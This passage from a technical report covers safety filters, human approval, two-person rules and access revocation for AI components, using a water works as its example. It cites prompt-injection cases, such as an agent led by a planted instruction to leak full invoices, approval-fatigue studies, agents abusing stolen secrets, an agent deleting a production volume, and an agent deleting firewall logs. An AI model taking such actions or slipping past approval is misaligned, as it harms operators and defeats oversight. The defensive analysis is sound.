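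Results vary widely in other tests. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced violations from 23% of steps to none without lowering performance. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed one difficult mission in 6 or 7 of 36 attempts without a safety shield and in 19 or 20 with one, so it still failed almost half the time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found no violations with a valid filter and some with an approximate one, though fewer than without a filter. This suggests that replacing an exact check with a learned estimate loses the guarantee of safety.

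A controller that keeps learning while a filter overrides it can register each override as an error and push harder to correct it. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), this drove the controller's adjustable settings to their maximum, which could make the aircraft less stable. The remedy was to remove the filter's effect from the error that the controller learned from. At the works, the data engineer should likewise mark every interval in which the fallback was in control before using the records to retrain the dosing model.

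### How often a safety limit fails on demand

A safety limit can itself fail without anybody noticing, because it does nothing on most days. Suppose the shut-off at the outlet has 0.02 undetected dangerous failures a year, or one every 50 years on average, and the works tests it once a year. The standard reliability function, which University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* also uses, is

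R(t) = e^(−λt),

where R(t) is the probability that a device works for at least time t and λ is its failure rate. A failure is about equally likely at any time of year, so it stays hidden for six months on average. The shut-off is therefore out of order for about 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time, which is also its average probability of failing when the works needs it.

Engineers call each such occasion a demand. With one demand every ten years (0.1 a year), the expected number of hazardous events is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years.

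Now suppose the shut-off is the only protection against the dosing model's 35 bad recommendations a year. Multiplying 35 by 0.01 gives 0.35 hazardous events, but this would be right only if nobody noticed the failed shut-off until the annual test and each later bad dose reached the town. More realistically, the first bad dose to get through exposes the failure and the works repairs it at once. There can then be no more hazardous events than failures, which is 0.02 a year. If demands arrive at random at a rate D and the works tests the shut-off at intervals of T, the rate of hazardous events is approximately

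h = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives between a failure and the next test.

| Demands a year | Hazardous events a year, tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00097 | 0.00008 |
| 35 | 0.0194 | 0.0135 |

Testing the shut-off monthly reduces the risk twelvefold when bad doses are rare but by only 30% when they are frequent, because the next bad dose then usually comes before the next test. A poor model therefore raises the rate of hazardous events twentyfold, from one in a thousand years to about one in fifty years, even though the shut-off is as reliable as before.

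Two international standards, IEC 61508 for functional safety in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries, rate a safety function by its average probability of failure on demand if demands occur no more than once a year, and by its dangerous failures per hour if they are more frequent. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, of which the fourth is the strictest. A 1% probability of failure on demand is on the border between the first and second levels. A rate of 0.02 dangerous failures a year is about 2.3 per million hours, which meets only the first level.

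IEC 61511 also forbids designers to assume that an ordinary control system causes a demand less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. The figure of 0.1 is therefore close to the best that the plant could claim for a conventional controller, and there is little basis for claiming a lower rate for an unverified AI model.

The band on the dosing model stops bad recommendations before they create demands. If it blocks all but 1 in 1,000 of the 35 bad recommendations a year, the rest cause only 0.035 demands a year, and the simple product applies again. Hobbs and colleagues similarly intend such limits to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

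### A sensor that both systems share

Multiplying two small failure probabilities gives the probability of both failures only if they are independent. Suppose the dosing model and the shut-off read the same chlorine analyser, which gets stuck at a low value 0.02 times a year. Each time, the model raises the dose and the shut-off stays open, so hazardous events also occur 0.02 times a year. If the shut-off had its own analyser and failed 1% of the time, the rate would be 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, a hundred times lower.

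Even separate devices can fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Two analysers may come from the same faulty batch, or one technician may calibrate both with the same contaminated solution. A usual way to estimate the effect is to assume that a fraction β of failures affects both devices. If each analyser has 0.02 hidden failures a year, the works tests both yearly, and either can trigger the shut-off, then the probability that both have failed is about

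((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2.

This is 0.00013 with β = 0 and 0.0011, about eight times as high, with β = 10%. Nearly all of the higher figure comes from the shared causes. A third identical analyser would therefore help very little, though one that works on a different principle and is calibrated by a different technician would help more.

Attackers make independence even harder to achieve because they can choose which parts fail and when. An intruder who can reach both the dosing model and the shut-off can disable the shut-off first and then raise the dose. The failure rates above cover only random faults, so they do not include this risk. This attack is much harder against a safety limit that cannot receive commands from the plant network, such as a mechanical stop that keeps the dosing valve from opening beyond a fixed point.

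Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous automatic protection can be when it has too much authority and relies on one sensor. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which did not use AI, pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air appeared too steep. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts. The two crashes killed 346 people.

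MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, compared with 0.6 degrees in an earlier design. It could also activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, so the limit on each movement did not cap the total. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and ignore them if they differed too much. The new version acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot push harder than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

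The deployer of an AI component should ask the same questions about its safety limits, because any device that can override the controller can also override it wrongly. A false alarm at the works' outlet would cut off the town's supply once the stored water ran out.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

Limits are easiest to design when stopping is safe. Sha describes an infusion pump that gives a patient more painkiller at the push of a button. A patient in severe pain may ask for too much, but the pump can withhold the dose, and the worst result is more pain. Stopping a ventilator or an aircraft in flight can kill, so a safety limit can't rely on shutting them down.

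For an aircraft, a safe condition can be a movement that it can repeat. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a plane that cannot hover but can circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft can similarly stay in a safe orbit. The circling plane will eventually run out of fuel, so somebody has to restore control or land it before then.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is a working example of an independent safety limit. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

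The collision avoidance system's designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting non-interference above preventing collisions makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot in a study thought that a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead them to do so. The designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded from the results that pilots would not find the system a nuisance if it acted only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

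Auto GCAS does not act if a system it relies on has failed. This is sensible with a pilot on board, who is usually conscious and can fly without it. If only an AI component were flying the aircraft, the failure would remove the protection and nobody would be there to take over, so such an aircraft needs a second fallback that uses different sensors.

Suppose an AI component adjusts the pressure and rate of a hospital ventilator. If the AI's settings become unsafe, the fallback can switch to fixed settings that a doctor chose for that patient, sound an alarm, and run on its own battery and pressure sensor. Nurses can also ventilate the patient by hand. The fixed settings may be wrong by the next morning if the patient's lungs get worse, so they mainly give staff time to act.

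Unlike a shut-off valve, which only has to close once, the fallback also has to keep working. If it fails on average once in 10,000 hours, its chance of failing, calculated with the reliability function, is 0.1% during 10 hours of use and about 7% during 30 days. Hospitals can keep this risk low by having a spare ventilator ready and replacing the faulty one within hours. Crews cannot replace a faulty flight computer over an ocean, which is one reason airliners have several.

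Where no safe state exists, a deployer should give the AI component less authority from the start. If a ventilator model can change the pressure by only 10% from the doctor's setting, the fallback only has to make a small correction. But the model then cannot respond fully to a patient whose condition changes suddenly, so a doctor has to be close enough to change the setting.

### Language models and functional-safety standards

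Since CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT, a language model at the works should not be the decision module, set the switching point or decide whether to override the shut-off. Calculating the risk also requires a failure rate for the safety limit, and nobody can give a reliable one for a model whose answer may change with the wording of its input. A language model could still summarise the shut-off's records for the engineer who reviews them.

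The agencies are less strict about other kinds of AI, but they warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend that owners set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend that owners update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

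Standards offer limited help so far. The agencies reported in 2025 that international technical standards for AI were broadly designed for IT, and that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards critical infrastructure requires. The three European documents they list as leading AI standards all deal with cybersecurity rather than with showing that dangerous failures are rare enough.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct software faults at every safety integrity level except the lowest of the four. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how AI could be part of a safety function or work alongside one, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. A water company that needs a certified safety function would therefore find it much easier to leave the AI model out of it and certify an analyser, a simple controller and a valve, for which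 failure data and test methods already exist.

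## Human approval and two-person rules

A shut-off valve can keep bad water out of the town, but no physical device or fixed rule can stop the maintenance agent from telling a contractor that a live pump is off. Deployers usually have a person approve such actions, but recent experiments suggest that people are much worse at this than deployers might hope.

### Before, during and after an action

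Zhou and Zhang distinguish an approval from the grant of authority that starts a task. The planner grants authority by asking the agent to arrange a repair of P-12, and later gives an approval by reading the agent's email to the contractor and allowing it to be sent. An approval should cover only the exact action the planner saw, so a later change to the contractor's address requires a new one.

People can also supervise an agent while it works or review its actions afterwards. ASD's ACSC recommends control points at all of these stages.

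| | What the person does | At the water works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Allows or refuses a proposed action | The planner reads each email to a contractor | The person may approve without looking |
| Supervision during | Watches and interrupts | The operator watches the chlorine level and can switch the model off | Harm may come before anyone reacts |
| Review after | Reads the log and reverses mistakes | The process engineer checks the week's deferred servicing | Some actions cannot be reversed |

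Only approval makes an action wait for a person's decision. A supervisor has to notice one bad step among hundreds of good ones without being prompted. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt the agent, which make the supervisor's job easier.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time, the right information, the competence to judge it and real freedom to refuse.

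Giving reviewers the information they need to judge a request is harder than it seems. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The reviewer can recognise the problem only if they know what went into the file and what the user originally asked for.

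One study tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
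| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but decisions took about twice as long. The advantage of the last prompt over the log could be due to chance. Even with that prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. In ordinary work nearly every request is harmless, and reviewers who expect no trouble probably check less carefully.

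The prompt also depends on software to work out the consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on its summary would get no warning of the violations it missed.

An approver's competence depends on the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The planner at the works can judge work orders well but can hardly judge scripts, so requests to run scripts should go to the data engineer.

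Freedom to refuse depends on the law and, just as much, on the workplace. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them disregard, override or reverse an output. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If the planner can approve with one click but has to justify every refusal in writing, the works is in effect pressuring the planner to approve.

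When a person refuses a request, the checkpoint should also block the refused outcome, such as any message to that contractor, and not just the one call. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit.

### Which actions need a person

Asking for approval of every action uses up the approver's attention, so a deployer has to choose which actions require it. An action needs approval most when staff cannot reverse it, when it could do great harm, or when it is new to the system. Novelty matters because past tests and records contain little evidence about how a new kind of action will turn out. ASD's ACSC similarly tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

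Its guidance of May 2026, written jointly with agencies from four other countries, contains a graded scheme. Several agents have to approve an action with moderate stakes. When the stakes are high, a person has to approve it as well. The works might apply the scheme like this:

| Action by the agent | Can staff undo it? | Worst likely result | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read P-12's fault history | Nothing to undo | None while the agent cannot send it out | Nobody |
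| Defer servicing of one pump by a week | Yes, until the pump fails | A pump failure | A second agent, within the fixed rules |
| Email a firm the works has never used | No | A leak of plant details | The planner |
| Delete five years of fault records | Only from a backup | Loss of the evidence behind every later repair | Two people |

Approval by several agents is the weakest part of the scheme because one planted instruction can mislead all of them, just as it can mislead both an agent and an AI judge. For deferring a pump's service, a fixed seven-day limit is probably a better safeguard than a second agent's opinion.

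ASD's ACSC also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that could label its own actions as routine could avoid approval. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, because deleting them would make later review impossible.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An operator at the works makes an error of commission by accepting a bad dose from the dosing model, and an error of omission by overlooking cloudy water because the model raised no alarm.

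Wrong suggestions that appear to come from an AI system can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers chose which suggestions were wrong, so the rates in a clinic may differ.

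AI advice can still improve decisions on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

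When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. This matters for approval prompts because an agent can attach a plausible document to a bad request.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate, but as a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Measured the same way, Chanda and colleagues' physicians abandoned right answers only 3% of the time, but they did so in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) in which the AI contradicted a right answer. A deployer who relies on people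 to catch an AI component's mistakes needs to know the rate for those cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Entering a different dose at the works should therefore be as easy as accepting the recommended one.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. This does not eliminate the problem, since the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues had already recorded their own answers when they deferred to the AI.

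Evidence from real work is more reassuring, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between clinical notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but a physician who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

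### Approval fatigue among users of AI agents

Agents make human approval harder because they generate many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. However, most of the requests were probably harmless, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

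Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that people do badly. The testers also had none of their own code at risk and might have been more careful at work. But even if they had stopped three times as many dangerous commands, most would have got through.

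Developers who carefully review the code their agents write often seem to take less care when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others, which suggests that warnings alone will not help much. However, heavy users may both see more incidents and approve more requests, and the sample was not representative.

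Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched off approval prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, so some reports involved both causes.

### Seventy-three harmful requests a year

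Suppose, using invented figures, that the maintenance agent performs 40 tasks a day and requests approval five times per task, and that 1 request in 1,000 would do harm if approved. The planner then receives 200 requests a day, or 73,000 a year, of which 73 would be harmful.

| Harmful requests the planner catches | Harmful requests approved a year |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 63 |

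Reviewing 200 requests a day at 33 seconds each takes an hour and 50 minutes. Mistaken refusals add to the burden. If the planner performed as well as the volunteers with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, they would catch 55 harmful requests a year but also refuse about 28 legitimate ones every day, or nearly 190 wrong refusals for each right one. A planner whose refusals are almost always wrong will soon refuse fewer requests.

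Removing routine approval requests could help. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The agent runs commands inside the sandbox without asking and requests approval only when it needs something outside the sandbox.

The same reduction would leave the planner with 32 requests a day and six times as long for each. Let r be the number of harmful requests a year among those removed, which would now go ahead without anyone looking, and let c be the share of the remaining harmful requests that the planner catches. The number that get through is

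M = r + (73 − r)(1 − c).

If none of the 73 harmful requests are among those removed (r = 0), and the extra time raises c from 50% to 90%, the number of harmful requests that get through falls from 37 to 7. If r = 10, 16 get through. If r is above about 32, more get through than before the change. If the planner's attention does not improve, the change gains nothing even with r = 0.

The calculation therefore assumes that the works can recognise harmless requests in advance and that the planner will use the extra time well. A sandbox supports the first assumption by limiting what a harmful command can reach. The second is doubtful because, even early on, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. The works probably needs to combine fewer requests with better information and a reviewer who understands the requests.

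An automated check can handle requests between the routine and the important. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users of current agents often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review whose workings they cannot inspect.

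### What a second person adds

Under a two-person rule, an action goes ahead only if two people approve it. If each reviewer catches half of the harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, a quarter get past both, and the works approves 18 harmful requests a year instead of 37. If each reviewer catches 90%, it approves fewer than one a year. The rule doubles the reviewing work and nearly doubles the number of mistaken refusals.

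Two reviewers who read the same AI summary are not independent. Suppose the summary leaves out the harmful detail in 40% of harmful requests, so that both reviewers miss those. In the other 60%, each misses one in six independently. Each still misses half overall (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5), but the chance that both miss the same request is

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.42.

The works then approves 30 harmful requests a year. The second reviewer prevents only a third as many harmful approvals as an independent reviewer would, at the same cost.

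Anthropic's figures show a similar overlap between the mistakes of human testers and those of its automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only 6. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The second reviewer should work from the original records and reach a decision before learning the first reviewer's. Anthropic applies a related idea to its check of an agent's commands. The check receives the commands and the user's messages but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Each reviewer should also know that the other may be relying on them, because people may otherwise be less careful if someone else is checking.

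Under a two-person rule, a dishonest insider, such as a planner who could otherwise approve the deletion of fault records alone, needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The protection disappears if the insider can use a colleague's account or choose a reviewer who approves everything. The software should therefore require two separate logins and assign the second reviewer.

Refusals should also lead to follow-up, because otherwise the planner can resubmit a bad request until a reviewer approves it. If a careless reviewer catches half of all bad requests, the chance that one is approved within three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A refused deletion, for example, should go to someone who will ask why the planner requested it. Two-person rules are less useful when a manager's staff are afraid to refuse the manager, which is a reason to choose a second reviewer from another department.

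### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act imposes a two-person rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from their faces on camera. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception can therefore cover some of the uses where a false match does the most damage, such as an arrest.

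According to the Act's recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The word "separately" rules out a second signature given without checking, but the Article does not require the two people to examine different evidence.

Suppose a stadium's system matches a visitor to someone on a list of banned fans, and two guards review the match. If both guards see the same pair of photographs under the words "97% match", the score may sway them both. It would be better to show the second guard the visitor's picture beside six similar faces, with no score, and ask which one matches, if any.

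### Processes faster than a person

ASD's ACSC warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. If an agent makes 10 calls a second and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, an hour of the agent's work takes 300 hours to check. PocketOS's agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically needed 16 seconds for even the shortest prompt, so a supervisor watching the agent would very probably have been too late. Software can wait for an answer, so an approval step could have stopped the deletion if somebody had read the request.

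A physical process often cannot wait. A person can control it only if

t(notice) + t(judge) + t(act) < t(harm).

Suppose closing a valve too fast can burst a water main within 2 seconds, while an operator needs 10 seconds to notice the alarm, 30 to judge it and 5 to act. Having the operator supervise each movement would give a false sense of safety, and requiring approval for each one could delay an urgent closure. The process engineer can instead approve a maximum closing speed in advance, which an automatic physical limit then enforces.

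The need for speed does not by itself justify letting an AI agent act without human approval. Suppose a security agent at the plant can disconnect infected computers within seconds, before an intruder reaches others. The agent can disconnect an office laptop first and have a person review the decision later, because the user loses only an hour's work and the action is easy to reverse. A person should still decide whether to disconnect the control-room screens, even though waiting gives the intruder more time, because the operator could be left unable to monitor the plant.

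The works also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. An email to a contractor can wait until morning, so silence should count as a refusal. Chlorine dosing has to continue, so if nobody responds to a doubtful recommendation, the works should switch to the simple controller that doses in proportion to flow.

The planner can check actions that went ahead without approval only by reviewing them afterwards. If the planner examines a random tenth of the year's 73,000 actions and recognises 90% of the harmful ones among them, they will find about 7 of the 73 harmful actions. They would probably find more in the same time by starting with large changes, new recipients and actions at unusual hours. A delay before deletions take effect, like the 48 hours that Railway introduced, gives the planner a chance to reverse them.

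## Withdrawing access and recovering after a failure

If the planner reviews Friday's log and finds that the maintenance agent has emailed equipment details to a stranger, the works has to end the harm, keep the plant running in the meantime and decide whether to restore the agent's access. Asking the stranger to delete the email would not end the harm, because the agent may already be writing another and a sub-agent may still be collecting records for it.

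| Step | Mechanism | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor outside the AI component compares its behaviour with set limits | The alarm comes late, or staff ignore it after many false ones |
| Restrict | The checkpoint refuses writes but still lets the component read or advise | The component has another route to the resource |
| Revoke | An administrator closes its account and cancels its keys and tokens | Tokens issued earlier keep working |
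| Stop pending work | Software ends sub-agents and holds queued actions | An email queued an hour ago still goes out |
| Hand over | An operator or a simple controller takes control | Staff are out of practice or don't know what the component has changed |
| Restore | Staff reload approved versions of the model, settings and data | The agent has altered the backup, or the backup contains the original fault |
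| Decide on readmission | Somebody who does not depend on the component reviews the cause and new tests | Pressure of work brings it back before anyone knows the cause |

The order of steps for withdrawing access depends on the process. An agent that is deleting records should lose its write permissions before anyone investigates. At a water treatment works, chlorine dosing has to continue, so an operator or a simple controller needs to be ready to take over at the moment the works restricts the dosing model.

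### A theft that took five minutes

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a security-testing framework built on AI agents, to search GitHub for secrets that applications use to log in. Agents then used the compromised applications inside the organisations that owned them. In one case, an agent went from searching for secrets to stealing data from a cloud vault in five minutes, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). Microsoft did not explicitly link this case to ARTEX, according to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*.

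Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that a security team could meet its target of acknowledging every alert within five minutes and still start investigating after the data had gone. Few industrial operators are that fast. In a survey by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, 15% contained incidents within minutes through automation, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026).

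Under the essay's remedy, the service that holds the data refuses any request outside the requester's assignment, without waiting to learn who is behind it. This works only if the permissions are narrow. If a thief steals a secret belonging to an application that is allowed to read the whole vault, the service will let the thief read it too. The deployer therefore also needs software that automatically restricts an account when its behaviour changes.

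Another intrusion that Microsoft investigated gave more warning. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that an attacker used one stolen application identity to map the victim's cloud systems for about 15.5 hours. The attacker used a second identity for the main destruction, which lasted about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts. Nobody could have responded well to the deletions as they happened, but defenders had more than 15 hours to notice the mapping. That would not have been easy, since the mapping consisted of successful requests at about 20 an hour.

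### Signals that should trigger a restriction

Outputs outside their permitted range are the easiest signal to act on. In a SANS Institute survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents did not know whether another 26% could. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends rejecting values beyond the equipment's limits and flagging those outside the normal operating range. A flagged value may be correct on an unusual day, so the works might wait for three in a row before restricting the dosing model to giving advice.

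Drift statistics compare a model's recent inputs or errors with those from its tests. They can reveal a gradual change while every output is still within range.

Refused and failed calls deserve attention even though they did no harm, because they can give warning before an attacker succeeds. Infobae reports that some of the attacks Microsoft studied contained failed requests to cloud services, followed by technical changes and then successful requests. In the destructive case, a failed request for the keys of a nonexistent storage account came immediately before the mass deletions, according to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*. Honest agents also get refusals, often several in a row when they retry, so the trigger for withdrawing access should give more weight to refusals for many different resources. Cybersecurity360 reports that Microsoft considers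 bursts of varied, unusual requests from one source the strongest sign of ARTEX.

Unusual data access is the hardest signal to define. ASD's ACSC describes an attacker who uses a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow to exploit the agent's excessive privileges. The resulting log entries carry the trusted agent's identity, so they look legitimate and delay detection. Counting files may not help either. In an example from Eurasia Review, a supplier's account properly reads thousands of one customer's engineering drawings overnight, then requests a single drawing of another customer's. Only checking the requests against the supplier's assignment shows that the last one is wrong.

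### Late detection against needless restriction

Suppose that every 15 minutes the works measures how far the downstream chlorine level falls short of its target. Normally the shortfall averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mg/L. After a switch to the second river, it averages 0.2 mg/L. The table shows what happens if software restricts the dosing model whenever the shortfall passes a threshold. The figures are invented and assume independent, normally distributed readings.

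| Restrict the model when | Needless restrictions a year | Average time to detect the switch |
|---|---|---|
| One reading exceeds 0.2 mg/L | 797 | 30 minutes |
| One reading exceeds 0.3 mg/L | 47 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| One reading exceeds 0.4 mg/L | 1 | 11 hours |
| The average of an hour's four readings exceeds 0.2 mg/L | 0.3 | 2 hours |

The lowest threshold would interrupt the model needlessly about twice a day, and operators would soon switch the monitor off. The threshold of 0.4 would leave the water underdosed for 11 hours. Using the hourly average would cause fewer needless interruptions than the 0.4 threshold and catch the underdosing sooner, because averaging partly cancels random errors but not the shift. In practice the gain would be smaller, since readings taken 15 minutes apart tend to err in the same direction. An average also hides brief faults. One shortfall of 0.6 mg/L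 raises it by only 0.15, so the works still needs a range limit that acts on single readings.

How many needless restrictions are acceptable depends on how much disruption each one causes. Limiting the dosing model to giving advice adds a little typing for the operator, so doing it needlessly once a week is tolerable, whereas closing the outlet to the town that often is not. Weak evidence should therefore trigger only mild, reversible restrictions.

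### Revoking credentials and stopping queued work

Revocation is often slow. The security company GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it had discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026 (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break*, 2026). GitGuardian sells products for this problem, but the explanation in the article's title is plausible, because an administrator who doesn't know which programs use a key will hesitate to cancel it.

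Some owners remove a leaked secret from view but leave it valid. In the destructive Azure case, an employee had posted one application's secret in a public GitHub discussion. Somebody later edited the message, but the secret remained in the edit history. Microsoft could not determine whether the attacker had used the secret.

Replacing a secret may not be enough either. In November 2026 attackers added credential-stealing code to two releases of Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports a warning from the security company StepSecurity that new stored secrets do not cancel identity tokens already issued. A machine that can request fresh tokens is also a credential in itself, as Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder put it. The works could deal with its maintenance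 agent in this order:

1. The checkpoint refuses every write by the agent, starting with its next call.
2. The access administrator closes the agent's account, so that it can obtain no new tokens.
3. The administrator cancels existing tokens and replaces every key the agent could read, including other programs' keys.
4. A program outside the agent ends the agent and all its sub-agents, using its own list of what is running.
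5. The mail server and maintenance system hold everything the agent has queued until the planner has read it.
6. The data engineer tries the old credentials to confirm that each system refuses them.

If the administrator cancelled the tokens before closing the account, the agent could request new ones. The checkpoint has to act first because some tokens keep working until they expire.

Stopping work halfway can also do damage. If the agent has cancelled a contractor's Tuesday visit but not yet booked the replacement for Thursday, nobody will come to repair pump P-12. Somebody has to go through the unfinished tasks and complete or reverse each one.

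### Logs and backups the agent cannot alter

In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. At the works, the checkpoint should record the agent's actions in the log, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete entries.

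The log can also make tampering visible. Each new entry gets a fingerprint computed from its own text and the previous fingerprint:

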